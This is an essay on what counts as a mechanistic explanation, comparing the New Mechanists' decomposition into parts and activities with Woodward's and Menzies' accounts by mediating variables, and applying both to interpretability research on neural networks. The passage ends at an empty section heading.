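# Mechanistic explanation by decomposition and by mediating variables

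## What "mechanistic" means, and what there is to explain in a neural network

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing how it works inside. Philosophers of science have two accounts of what such a description must contain. In the first, it identifies the system's parts, what each part does and how the parts are organized. In the second, it traces the causal path from whatever triggers the behaviour, through the variables in between, to the behaviour itself. Philosophers disagree about whether describing the organized parts adds anything to a well-traced causal path. Since about 2020, the dispute has also applied to research on trained neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image classifiers. Researchers who try to explain these networks call their work "mechanistic interpretability" and draw on both accounts, often without separating them.

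### Two answers about a refrigerator

In many refrigerators, the closing door pushes in a small spring-loaded button in the cabinet frame, which switches off the light. KitchenAid's *How to Test if the Door Switch is Activated* describes this arrangement.

One answer lists the parts and their layout: a button, a spring that holds it out, a door that pushes it in, a lamp that depends on the switch, and an arrangement in which the door meets the button. Another answer is that the door's position changes the state of the switch, which changes the light. The two answers are compatible, and most people would accept either, but the causal path in the second leaves out the spring and the button's location.

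Four terms make this more exact. The first is the *phenomenon*, the behaviour or capacity that someone wants to explain. Here, it is that the light goes out when the door closes. Explaining a different phenomenon in the same appliance, such as how the food stays cold, would involve different parts.

A *variable* is anything that can take different values. Let Door be 0 when the door is open and 1 when it is closed, Switch 0 when the button is out and 1 when it is in, and Light 0 for off and 1 for on. A *causal graph* draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects:

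Door → Switch → Light

The arrows represent the equations Switch = Door and Light = 1 − Switch. The graph assumes an electricity supply and a working bulb without including variables for them, much as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) assumes oxygen in its model of a gas grill. The same entry notes that whether a cause is direct depends on the choice of variables. Without Switch in the model, Door is a direct cause of Light. If the model instead includes Switch and a further variable for the electrical contact behind the button, Switch is no longer a direct cause of Light.

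An *ideal intervention* sets one variable from outside and affects the outcome only through that variable. KitchenAid recommends one as a repair test, pressing the button by hand with the door open to see whether the light goes out. Pressing the button replaces the equation Switch = Door with Switch = 1 and leaves the other equation alone, so Door stays at 0 and Light drops to 0. *Causation and Manipulability*, another entry in the same encyclopedia, gives the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for such an intervention. It must override the variable's usual causes and leave the outcome's other causes unchanged. It also must not affect the outcome by another route or be caused by anything that does. Giving patients a drug can violate the condition about routes, because the act of treatment may itself help them recover even when the drug does nothing.

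In some refrigerators, according to the sensor maker Littelfuse, a magnet on the door instead activates a sensor behind the panel of the frame, and a controller then turns the light off. Someone opening and closing the door could not tell the two designs apart. The three-variable graph is also the same for both, except that "Switch" becomes "Sensor", so showing how they differ requires a more detailed graph or a list of the parts.

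### What a trained network consists of

A neural network is a mathematical function made of a great many small arithmetic steps. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. A unit in the network, or *neuron*, multiplies each number that reaches it by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. With two inputs this might be

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

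where w₁, w₂ and the constant b come from training and the result a is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons form *layers*, each of which operates on the activations of the layer before. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data, and after that the weights stay put, while the activations differ from input to input. No engineer decides what a given neuron is for.

Most current language models are *transformers*. They take a sequence of *tokens*, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024), and compute how probable each possible next token is. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to every vector, and the running sum is called the *residual stream*. A layer's *attention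 heads* work in parallel and carry information from one token's vector to another's. Its *feedforward block*, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a set of ordinary neurons that transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the result into probabilities. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. In large models, the residual stream can hold tens of thousands of numbers per token, and each feedforward block typically has four times as many neurons as there are numbers in a token's vector.

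Researchers can read and change any of these numbers exactly, as often as they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this is a strange position for an empirical science. It is like that of a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move single atoms at will, but still cannot predict the weather.

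They also describe the limiting case, a record of the network's entire computation on one input x, down to the output y. This *trace* is a formal proof that the network maps x to y. It includes every neuron involved and every causal step, so it seems to satisfy both accounts of mechanistic explanation. Yet hardly anyone would learn anything from it, because it is as long as the computation itself, covers only one input, and doesn't show which steps matter or what would happen on a slightly different input.

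In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat the full computation as a causal graph from input to output, but they find it too large to serve as the explanation. They look for a smaller graph that keeps only the most important intermediate variables (*mediators*). In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that neurons and attention heads often don't correspond to any meaningful role. The architecture's own components may therefore be the wrong parts to use in an explanation, even though together they make up the whole network.

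A trace also doesn't identify a phenomenon to explain. "How does this network work?" is too vague to answer, but "how does this language model continue the sequence ABABA with B?" is specific enough to investigate. Williams and colleagues therefore argue against separating "mechanistic" research from the study of behaviour. Researchers have to observe and describe what a model does, including where it fails, before they can look for a mechanism that explains it.

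### Four uses of one word

The researcher Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", and it first appeared in the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. Olah wanted a name that would set the work apart from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's output. The name then travelled a long way. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four things that people now mean by it:

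- In the *narrow technical* use, it covers research that discovers causal mechanisms behind all or part of the change from input to output, at the level of the network's internal representations. Testing a model only by its inputs and outputs does not qualify. Neither does showing that some activation correlates with, say, the grammatical role of a word.
- In the *broad technical* use, any description of a model's internals counts, including that correlation.
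- The *narrow cultural* use picks out a community, many of whose members came to language models from outside the field, out of concern about the risks of AI.
- The *broad cultural* use takes in all interpretability research, especially on language models.

The cultural uses lead to odd classifications. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular guide in which the researcher Neel Nanda counted activation patching (running a network with an internal value from another run) as mechanistic, but not a well-known paper that used the technique to edit a model. The community has since also taken up gradient-based saliency, which the name was meant to exclude. These uses don't specify what an explanation must contain.

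In the narrow technical sense, a "mechanistic" explanation identifies a causal mechanism inside the network. A standard example is the *induction head*, an attention head that helps a model continue repeated patterns. Given ABABA, certain heads pick out an earlier A, others attend to the token that followed it, and the model predicts B.

An explanation based on induction heads would not meet a still narrower requirement that Saphra and Wiegreffe find in recent work on causal interpretability. Under this requirement, an explanation must trace the complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Induction heads are only part of that path. A complete explanation would also show how the model identifies ABABA as a repeating two-token pattern, and how attending to an earlier B leads it to predict another B. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this requirement would exclude most early work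 in the field and that few researchers have adopted it.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives one precise version of completeness, called complete mediation. A set of neurons *completely mediates* the effect of changing the input from x to x′ if setting them to the values they have on x′, while the input remains x, is enough to produce the output for x′. This is a weaker test of understanding than it sounds, because in a plain layered network the set of all neurons in any one layer passes automatically, since the input affects the output only through them. Completeness is informative only when the set is small or when someone can say what its neurons represent.

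### Reverse engineering and causal chains

The field's best-known definition of its aim comes from Elhage and colleagues, who set out to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers", as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They write that this means having to "break models down into human-interpretable pieces". The definition describes the aim in terms of parts but does not specify a method, so it leaves open whether researchers must intervene on the pieces or can simply inspect them.

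Mueller and colleagues start from the literature on causality, where a mechanism is a chain of causes and effects leading from an initial cause to a final effect. Many of the field's methods fit that definition because they change something inside the network and measure the output. Sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few active "features", do not fit it because on their own they yield only correlations. Someone who uses one to list a model's features is breaking the model into interpretable pieces but has not yet established a causal chain.

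The field has not divided into two camps along this line. Mueller and colleagues keep reverse engineering as the goal, and equate the algorithm to be recovered with a complete causal graph. They use "component" mainly for neurons and attention heads, which they admit is imprecise, and treat all components as causal nodes between input and output. A philosopher of the parts-based school would reserve "component" for a part that contributes to the phenomenon being explained.

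Other papers also mix the two vocabularies. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) states that the field's objective is to "reverse engineer model computation into components", and pursues it with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a given variable. The glossary of *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) has a single entry for "causal/computation graph". The graph's variables are nodes that store intermediate results, and a "circuit" is a subset of the graph that can reproduce the model's behaviour on its own. This definition of a circuit could come from either tradition, because a circuit is both a part of the model and a set of causal paths from input to output.

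Ayonrinde and Jaburi recently proposed defining mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations with four properties. The explanations are *model-level*, meaning that they concern the network that outputs probabilities, not the larger product with its prompts, tools and sampling rules. They are *ontic*, meaning that they refer to real entities, which rules out explaining a pen's fall from a desk by a push from the aether. They are *falsifiable*, so evidence could count against them. They are also *causal-mechanistic*.

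This last property combines both accounts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it partly by a system's relevant components, their organization and their interactions, which is very nearly what the philosophers called the New Mechanists require. They also require the explanation to provide a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. This second condition describes a causal path, and it matches their standard of *explanatory faithfulness*, under which a good explanation has to agree with the model's activations at every layer as well as with its output. They present the two conditions as one requirement, but research can satisfy one without the other. The work on induction heads, for example, identifies components, their organization and their interactions, but leaves gaps at both ends of the causal chain.

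Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate "no gaps" with a metal rod that expands when heated because its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases their average spacing. The example leaves out a step, since stronger vibration increases the spacing only because atoms resist squeezing more than stretching. The omission is minor because, as *Causal Models* makes clear, whether one variable acts directly on another depends on which variables are in the model, and one can usually insert more. A neural network is unusual in having a natural lowest level, which is its individual arithmetic operations. At that level, every input has a chain without gaps, called the trace, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves regard the trace as a poor explanation. A useful explanation must therefore group steps together or leave some out, and the two accounts offer different grounds for choosing which steps to group or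 omit.

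## Explanation by decomposition into parts and activities

A group of philosophers called the *New Mechanists* explain a behaviour by looking for the parts that contribute to it. The best-known members are William Bechtel, Carl Craver, Lindley Darden, Stuart Glennan and Peter Machamer, and most of their examples come from neurobiology and from molecular and cell biology. Biologists seldom explain things by deriving them from laws of nature, as an older view of explanation required. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 with both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", and none with both "law" and "protein synthesis".

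### What counts as a mechanism

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as entities and activities whose organization makes them "productive of regular changes". These changes lead from the conditions in which the mechanism starts to those in which it finishes. Entities are things such as molecules and membranes. Activities are what entities do, and scientists usually name them with verbs such as *bind*, *open* and *repel*. The definition includes both because there are no activities without entities, and entities cause things only by doing something. "Regular" means that the mechanism always or mostly works in the same way under the same conditions.

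Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its component parts, their operations and their organization. They prefer "operation" to "activity" because it draws attention to the part that undergoes the change as well as the part that brings it about. When a heart pumps, the chambers contract and the blood moves. They also leave out the start and finish, which they think encourage people to picture every mechanism as a line. Many mechanisms contain loops. When cells break down sugar, for example, they make a compound called acetyl-CoA, and if too much of it builds up, it inhibits an enzyme that works earlier in the same chain. (Machamer and colleagues do allow for cycles.)

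In 1996 Glennan defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts "according to direct causal laws". This was arguably the first definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). Machamer and colleagues object that biologists rarely have such laws to cite. No law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, for instance. In 2002 Glennan replaced the laws with "direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations", which describe how a change in one part brings about a change in another.

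Glennan and others have since put the shared core of these definitions into a minimal version. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. This version doesn't require regularity or a function, so that it can include mechanisms that work only once or serve no purpose. It still requires a phenomenon, which determines what belongs to the mechanism and what is merely nearby.

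### A neuron from start to finish

When chemicals called neurotransmitters from other cells reach the branches (dendrites) of a nerve cell, or neuron, it releases neurotransmitters of its own at its other end, the axon terminal. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, summarizes the textbook explanation. Neurotransmitter molecules bind to channels in the dendrite's membrane, and the channels open. Positively charged sodium ions rush in and make the inside of the cell less negative at that point, a change called *depolarization*. Depolarization opens nearby voltage-sensitive channels, more sodium enters, and the cascade travels along the neuron to the axon terminal. There, calcium channels open, calcium enters, and small sacs of neurotransmitter fuse with the membrane and release their contents.

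Machamer and colleagues work through one step of this, the depolarization of the axon terminal, in an idealized version that they base on a 1992 textbook. At the start, the fluid inside the membrane is at about −70 millivolts relative to the fluid outside. A channel protein sits in the membrane. One section of it has a corkscrew shape and carries evenly spaced positive charges. Another section forms a hairpin turn with its own pattern of charges. Depolarization is already spreading along the axon towards the channel. Then:

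1. The spreading depolarization repels the positive charges on the corkscrew.
2. The corkscrew rotates and opens a pore through the membrane.
3. The protein bends and the hairpin moves into the pore, where its charges make the channel selective for sodium.
4. Sodium ions move into the cell by diffusion and electrical attraction.

At the finish, there is more sodium inside, and the voltage has risen, to a peak of roughly +50 millivolts.

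The organization here is both spatial and temporal. The positive charges have to lie on a section that can turn, the hairpin has to be next to the pore, and the pore has to open before sodium can pass. The same molecules in a test tube would not depolarize anything. Machamer and colleagues avoid the words "input" and "output" because the shape of the protein, the concentrations on the two sides of the membrane, the temperature and the acidity all affect what happens next, but none of them is an input. There is also no output, because the process finishes with sodium inside the cell.

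### What an arrow leaves out

Someone could draw the same process as a causal graph:

Nearby voltage → Channel → Sodium inside → Local voltage

The graph gives the correct order and would predict the results of many interventions. New Mechanists also want to know what the channel does (it opens a pore), how it does it (through repulsion between like charges), and why this arrangement of parts depolarizes the terminal. For Machamer and colleagues, each arrow in a scheme A → B → C stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can name that activity.

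Their main historical example is protein synthesis. Cells build proteins by stringing amino acids together in a definite order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of where this happens and where the energy comes from, but it had no step for putting the amino acids in order. James Watson proposed such a step in 1954. He suggested that RNA has holes whose shapes depend on the surrounding bases, and that each kind of amino acid fits into its own kind of hole. The proposal was plausible but wrong. DNA sequences vary a great deal between species, but the RNA in ribosomes, which makes up most of the RNA in the cell, is very similar across species. Holes in it could hardly account for so many different proteins. Biologists later found that a separate RNA molecule, messenger RNA, carries a copy of the DNA sequence, and that its bases form hydrogen bonds with matching bases on the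 small RNA molecules that deliver the amino acids.

RNA stood between DNA and protein in both versions, so the later one kept the causal order at that level of detail but changed the activity. A defender of causal graphs can answer that the discovery only added more variables between RNA and protein, and much of the dispute about components is over whether that answer is good enough. Machamer and colleagues acknowledge that an account of parts and activities can be easy to follow and still be false. Watson's holes, for example, made protein synthesis *intelligible* because anyone could see how they might produce the result.

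The demand for activities is harder to meet in trained networks. At the lowest level, nearly every arrow in a network stands for one of a few well-understood arithmetic operations. An informative activity, such as "copies the token that followed the last A", is performed by a larger group of operations, which a researcher has to find first.

### Taking a system apart

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) describe two main methods scientists use to find the parts of a system. *Decomposition* divides a system into its parts or its behaviour into component tasks, and *localization* assigns the tasks to the parts. Both are heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but sometimes fail.

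Researchers begin with the phenomenon and the conditions under which it occurs. Yeast cells, for example, ferment sugar only when glucose and the compound ADP are available and oxygen is not. Researchers then divide the behaviour by function and the system by structure. In functional decomposition, a biochemist studying how cells obtain energy breaks the process into reactions, each of which turns one substance into another. For structural decomposition of the cell, biologists used the electron microscope. In 1952 George Palade found that the *mitochondrion*, a small body inside the cell, has an inner membrane with many folds. Biologists knew about such structures for several years before they understood their function.

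Localization matches activities to parts. By the middle of the twentieth century, cell biologists had divided energy production into three main operations and found a place for each: one in the fluid outside the mitochondrion, one in its interior and one on its folds. A successful match is evidence for both decompositions, since two groups of researchers arrived at them by different routes. Bechtel and Abrahamsen give the example of the Golgi apparatus, which some biologists took for an artifact of their staining methods. Palade and Albert Claude argued this in 1949 and showed that they could produce similar structures from materials like those in the stains. Palade later found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell packs them into small sacs. After that, serious investigators stopped doubting that the apparatus existed.

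The last step is *recomposition*, which means putting the parts back together, on paper or in a model, to see whether they would produce the phenomenon. For a simple system, people do this by imagining a diagram in motion. The psychologist Mary Hegarty found that people solving pulley problems worked out the movement of one pulley at a time, although real pulleys all move at once. They also found it harder to reason backwards through the system than forwards. People lose track when a system has many interacting parts, so scientists turn to scale models, equations or computer simulations.

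First attempts at decomposition are often too simple. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, describes a common sequence of revisions. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to a single area of the brain. In 1874 Carl Wernicke split language into several tasks and assigned them to different areas. Later researchers added feedback between areas. Bechtel and Richardson think a crude first proposal is useful because researchers can learn from its failures what to revise.

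The functional decomposition can also be wrong from the start, if investigators divide the task as they would have programmed it. James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed with two weighted arms on a spindle. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. A programmer might instead have a machine measure the engine's speed and calculate a correction. No part of Watt's governor does either of these things. But its parts do have distinct tasks, and Bechtel advises finding out what the parts do before deciding what the tasks are.

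### When parts interact too strongly

Decomposition works best on systems that the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called *nearly decomposable*. In such a system, the interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible, and the links within each subsystem are generally stronger. Near-decomposability explains Simon's observation in *The Architecture of Complexity* that scientists constantly treat very complex subsystems as if they were elementary and "usually get away with it".

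A small invented example makes this concrete. Suppose subsystem A has an internal setting u and subsystem B has an internal setting v, and each also responds to the other's activity with strength c:

a = u + c·b  
b = v + c·a

Solving for A's activity gives a = (u + c·v) / (1 − c²). If c is 0.1, then a is about 1.01u + 0.10v, and someone who ignored B would be roughly right about A. If c is 0.9, then a is about 5.26u + 4.74v. B's setting then matters to A's activity almost as much as A's own, so that activity can't be attributed to A alone.

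These equations are linear, so an investigator who can vary u and v separately can still measure both effects. When interactions are nonlinear, it may be impossible to disentangle the influences of connected subsystems, as the essay *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out. In an artificial neuron, for example, a small change in one input has no effect while the weighted sum stays below zero, so that input's contribution depends on the values of the others.

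In *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, Povich and Craver retell Simon's reason for expecting near-decomposability in living things. Two watchmakers are often interrupted. Tempus has to hold every piece in place until the watch is complete, so each interruption forces him to start again. Hora builds stable components first and loses only the one in hand. Evolution is also interrupted, so the systems that survive are likely to be built from stable components, as Hora's watches are. It is unclear how far this reasoning applies to neural network training, which adjusts all the weights together and never has to assemble a component separately.

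Bechtel and Richardson had already considered neural networks in 1993, when cognitive scientists used small "connectionist" networks as models of the mind. Their book *Discovering Complexity* discusses interconnected networks near its end, after the chapters on localization, in a part titled "Emergent Mechanism". According to Levy's *Three Kinds of New Mechanism* (2013), Bechtel and Richardson accept that decomposition and localization may fail when components are spread out or when their roles are not independent enough. A network in which every unit connects to every other is an obvious candidate for both problems.

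Bechtel was more optimistic four years later because he saw researchers moving from totally interconnected networks towards modular ones. His main example was a 1991 system with three separate networks and a fourth that selected which of them would respond. The system had to report either a letter's identity or its location. During training, one network came to handle identity and another location, without engineers assigning those roles. This is evidence that learning can divide up a task. But the designers had supplied the separate networks, and training determined only which one did what, so the result doesn't show that a single large network would develop such divisions.

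Bechtel's more general defence is that components need only be independent enough for someone to say what each one does. Researchers had identified 32 brain regions in the macaque visual system, with roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all those possible, yet different regions process colour, shape and movement. Silberstein and Chemero, however, argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that some explanations in neuroscience satisfy neither decomposition nor localization, so mechanists must either stretch their account or admit counterexamples. Povich and Craver stretch the account by counting a regular network of simple nodes as a mechanism, even though it may have no intermediate organization between the nodes and the whole. If it has none, one can describe only what the whole network does or what each node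 does.

### Aggregates and levels

Not every whole with parts is a mechanism. The weight of a bag of sand is the sum of the weights of its grains, however they are arranged. Philosophers call such a property an *aggregate*. In a mechanism, the arrangement of the parts matters. In Povich and Craver's example, two stacked toothpicks can catapult a raisin, although neither could do so alone.

Many systems mix the two. A transformer's residual stream resembles an aggregate in that it is a running sum, but what a later head adds depends on what earlier heads have written. Removing an early head therefore removes its term and changes many later ones.

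Parts can themselves be mechanisms, and this nesting is what New Mechanists mean by *levels*. The opening of the sodium channel is one level below the depolarization of the terminal if the channel is a component in the mechanism for depolarization. That mechanism is in turn a component of the larger one by which neurons signal to each other. Povich and Craver distinguish this sense of "level" from several others:

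- *Size.* Components are never larger than the whole, but two things of different sizes need not be at different levels. It makes no sense to ask whether a horse is at a higher or lower level than a hippocampus, unless the hippocampus is part of that horse.
- *Abstraction.* A program and the circuits that run it are two descriptions of one whole, and neither is a part of the other.
- *Position in a causal path.* Neuroscientists call some visual areas "higher" because they receive signals from others. They are downstream, and the earlier areas are not parts of them.

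The layers of a neural network are not levels under the last of these distinctions. Layer 40 of GPT-3 comes after layer 3 but does not contain it. An attention head is at a lower level than the model's ability to continue the sequence ABABA only if the head contributes to that ability, so no single set of levels applies to everything a network does.

### The quarter-neuron

Franklin-Hall accepts that explanations often show how things work, but argues that the New Mechanists have not said which descriptions of parts and activities succeed. The argument depends on three bad models of a neuron releasing neurotransmitter. All three describe organized parts that change in a regular way and connect the start of the process to its end.

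Franklin-Hall describes three faulty models of how a neuron releases neurotransmitter. In the first, neurotransmitter binding makes the nearby membrane vibrate slightly, and calcium enters after the vibration. Even if both statements are always true, the model fails because the vibration is a side effect that contributes nothing to the release. Franklin-Hall calls this a *causation error*. The second model divides the neuron into four large chunks between the dendrites and the axon terminal. A change in each chunk changes the next, and the fourth releases the neurotransmitter. Every causal claim in this model is correct, but the parts are arbitrary, which is a *carving error*. The third model makes a *zooming error* by describing the whole neuron atom by atom.

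The carving error is easy to make with a network. For example, we could divide GPT-3's 96 layers into four blocks of 24. Each block transforms its input and passes on the result, and the four in sequence produce the output, but hardly anyone would accept this division as an explanation of how the model continues a sentence.

Levy distinguishes three claims that go by the name of the new mechanism. *Causal mechanism*, which Glennan defends, is the metaphysical thesis that, outside fundamental physics, one thing causes another in virtue of a mechanism that connects them. *Explanatory mechanism* is the thesis that explaining a phenomenon requires information about its underlying parts and their organization. Craver holds this thesis but rejects the causal one. *Strategic mechanism*, whose clearest advocates are Bechtel and Richardson, recommends methods such as decomposition and localization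 for systems that sufficiently resemble machines. Someone can accept one claim without the others. For instance, someone can believe that natural selection consists entirely of interactions among organisms and still think that statistics about populations explain it best.

Franklin-Hall criticizes explanatory mechanism. Biologists don't divide neurons into quarters, and decomposition can serve them well as a strategy even if nobody can state what makes their divisions right. The worry about highly interconnected networks is about the strategy, because a network might have a good explanation in terms of parts that these methods would never find.

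Mechanists have a good reply on causation. Craver and Glennan adopt Woodward's account, on which a cause is something that could in principle be manipulated to change its effect. Vibrating the membrane by hand would not bring in the calcium, so the vibration does not count as a cause. Franklin-Hall calls this move perfectly reasonable, but adds that mechanists who borrow a theory of causation have not contributed one. That complaint is about credit, and the borrowed theory still excludes the bad model. Machamer and others prefer to say that causes are activities. This reply is weaker, because they also hold that no general description separates activities from everything else. They can reject the vibration only on the grounds that competent scientists don't count it as an activity.

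Carving is harder. Craver lists several marks of a real component, and Franklin-Hall checks the quarter-neuron against each:

- *Scientists should be able to detect it with independent devices.* They can detect the properties of a quarter-neuron with ordinary laboratory equipment. An electron micrograph shows how dense the material is in each region, and the scientist decides where one part ends and the next begins.
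- *Manipulating it should change other things.* It does.
- *It should exist under normal conditions.* It does.
- *Its properties should be stable.* Some stability is too easy to achieve, and demanding the most stable parts would lead to fundamental particles. Many proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity. A compromise is to require that a part's relevant properties hold wherever the behaviour of the whole does. But a quarter-neuron keeps its ability to pass on the signal over just that range.

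It also passes Craver's more sophisticated test of mutual manipulability, which requires that changing the part can change the whole and the reverse.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen reply that most ways of dividing a system produce pieces that perform no operation, and that scientists look for *working parts*. This rules out random cubes but not the quarter-neuron, which does pass on a signal. A better reply draws on localization. Channels match operations that researchers identified on other grounds, such as the selective entry of sodium, whereas no one studying function independently has ever needed to posit a quarter-neuron. Franklin-Hall could answer that this only moves the question to what makes a functional decomposition a good one. The question does move there, but an independent match is still more than the four marks provide.

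Povich and Craver say that mechanisms divide most naturally at the interfaces between nearly decomposable components, which suggests another reply. The boundary between two quarter-neurons is not such an interface, because the signal crosses it just as it crosses any other point on the axon. This seems the most promising of the standards, but near-decomposability is a matter of degree, and someone still has to decide which interactions to count. The standard also gives no guidance for a system that isn't nearly decomposable, and a trained network may be one.

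These difficulties also apply to levels, since a level consists of components. New Mechanists must also explain why they stop after opening one black box, since they think that opening it improves an explanation. Machamer and colleagues say that each field stops at the parts it regards as unproblematic, which for molecular biology are molecules and ions. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species. Bechtel and Abrahamsen give a more substantial reply, describing a "cascade of explanations" in which each level accounts for a different phenomenon. For example, the chemistry of the sodium channel explains why the channel opens, but the explanation of why the neuron fires includes only the channel and not its chemistry.

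A committed reductionist can respond that the atomic model would be the best explanation of both, and that people settle for less only because their minds can't take it in. Biologists can't test this claim by writing out a neuron atom by atom. Researchers who study neural networks can print the equivalent, the trace, for any input, but they still look for a different kind of explanation.

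## Explanation by mediating variables

Several New Mechanists borrow their account of causation from James Woodward, who also has an account of explanation. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) argues that a successful explanation shows how an outcome would have differed if someone had intervened on the things it depends on. He later described this as answering *what-if-things-had-been-different questions*. The button explains why the refrigerator light went off because the light would have stayed on if the button had stayed out. This explanation requires neither a law of nature nor a named activity linking the button to the lamp.

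In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue that an explanation is deeper when it answers a wider range of these what-if questions. They contrast deep explanations, such as Newton's of the tides, with shallow ones, such as that a car accelerated because Mary pressed the gas pedal. The explanation about Mary covers what would have happened if she had not pressed the pedal. A mechanic's explanation would also cover what would have happened if the fuel line had been blocked or the clutch had slipped.

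### Parts that can change one at a time

Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, extends this account to mechanisms and begins with a block sliding down a slope. Gravity pulls the block down and friction resists, so its acceleration is

a = g sin θ − μg cos θ

where g is the strength of gravity, θ is the angle of the slope and μ depends on the two surfaces. On a 30-degree slope with μ = 0.2, the block accelerates at about 3.2 metres per second squared. If someone greases the slope and μ falls to 0.1, the figure rises to about 4.1.

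The rule that friction is a fixed fraction of the force pressing the block against the slope is only approximate, and grease or sandpaper will change the fraction. Although the rule is not a law of nature, Woodward thinks it can still explain the motion because it is *invariant*, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions on its variables. For example, pressing the block harder against the slope increases the friction in proportion, within limits. The correlation between barometer readings and storms is not invariant, because it would disappear if someone set the barometer's dial by drawing random numbers.

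Woodward then proposes four conditions that any acceptable model of a mechanism must meet:

1. It describes an organized set of parts.
2. An invariant generalization describes how each part behaves.
3. Each of these generalizations can change without the others changing.
4. Together, they show how the overall output would vary if someone changed the inputs to the parts, or the parts themselves.

The third condition is *modularity*, which means that the rule for one part can change without changing the rule for another. Greasing the slope changes the friction but not the pull of gravity along it. Moving the apparatus to the Moon would change the force that presses the block against the slope, but friction would remain the same fraction of that force. If changing the rule for one supposed part always changes the rule for another, Woodward takes this as a sign that the division into parts is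 wrong.

Jacob and Monod's model of enzyme production in *E. coli* shows how a modular model can predict the effect of a mutation. The bacterium makes enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. In the model, a regulatory gene produces a repressor protein, which attaches to the DNA and blocks the genes for the enzymes. When lactose is present, some of it turns into a related sugar, allolactose, which binds to the repressor and disables it, so the cell makes the enzymes. According to this model, mutants that can't make the repressor should produce the enzymes at full rate with or without lactose, and such mutants do. If lactose switched the enzyme genes on directly, the mutants would still need lactose. The prediction depends on modularity because it assumes that losing the repressor doesn't change how the enzyme genes work.

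Woodward also uses the bacterium to argue against defining causes by their activities. Machamer and colleagues list four kinds of activity that are basic in molecular biology: geometrical-mechanical, electro-chemical, energetic and electro-magnetic. The individual steps may well fit the list, but the overall relation between allolactose and the enzymes doesn't, because allolactose passes no energy to them and only stops something that was blocking their production. Counting any chain of listed activities as productive doesn't solve the problem, since a cause of a cause of an outcome is not always a cause of that outcome. Woodward still counts lactose as a cause of the enzymes' production, because anyone who controls the lactose controls the enzymes.

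Modularity is a demanding condition, and Woodward doubts that much of psychology meets it. Psychologists' diagrams of mental processes rarely come with evidence that anyone could change one component without changing the others. The philosopher Cartwright, in *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, thinks the condition is far too strong as a requirement on causes, because it implies that nothing can be a cause unless it can be changed separately.

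### A path from input to output

Woodward's conditions still begin with organized parts. In a 2012 paper, *The Causal Structure of Mechanisms*, the philosopher Peter Menzies tries to define mechanisms with equations alone. The phenomenon is a relation between an input and an output. Its mechanism is a modular set of equations that yields this relation when one substitutes each equation into the next. For the refrigerator, substituting Switch = Door into Light = 1 − Switch gives Light = 1 − Door, which is the phenomenon. A component is a variable on a path from the input to the output, such as Switch.

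This proposal gives activities no role. According to 清水 (Shimizu)'s Japanese commentary on the paper, *Menzies「メカニズムの因果的構造」（2012）*, Menzies considers them an unnecessary detour. Craver already relies on interventions to say what makes an activity causal, so one might as well describe the interventions directly. Interventions also explain what scraping, pushing and burning have in common that makes them all causes, which the New Mechanists leave open. Cartwright replies that these activities have nothing in common and that this is not a problem, because "cause" is a loose everyday word that different sciences make precise in different ways.

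Not every chain of causes is a mechanism. In an example that Menzies borrows, an enemy pushes a boulder towards a walker, who sees it coming, ducks and survives. Let P be 1 if the enemy pushes the boulder, D be 1 if the walker ducks and S be 1 if the walker survives. Then D = P, and S = 1 unless the enemy pushes the boulder and the walker doesn't duck. The push causes the ducking and the ducking causes the survival, but substituting P for D gives S = 1 whatever P is. Menzies concludes that the chain isn't a mechanism by which pushing boulders causes survival.

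Cartwright would keep the combined equation, since it can be very useful to know that a system produces the same result whatever the input. But the substitution hides the fact that boulders are dangerous. To recover that fact, one has to measure each path's effect separately.

### Four effects of one change

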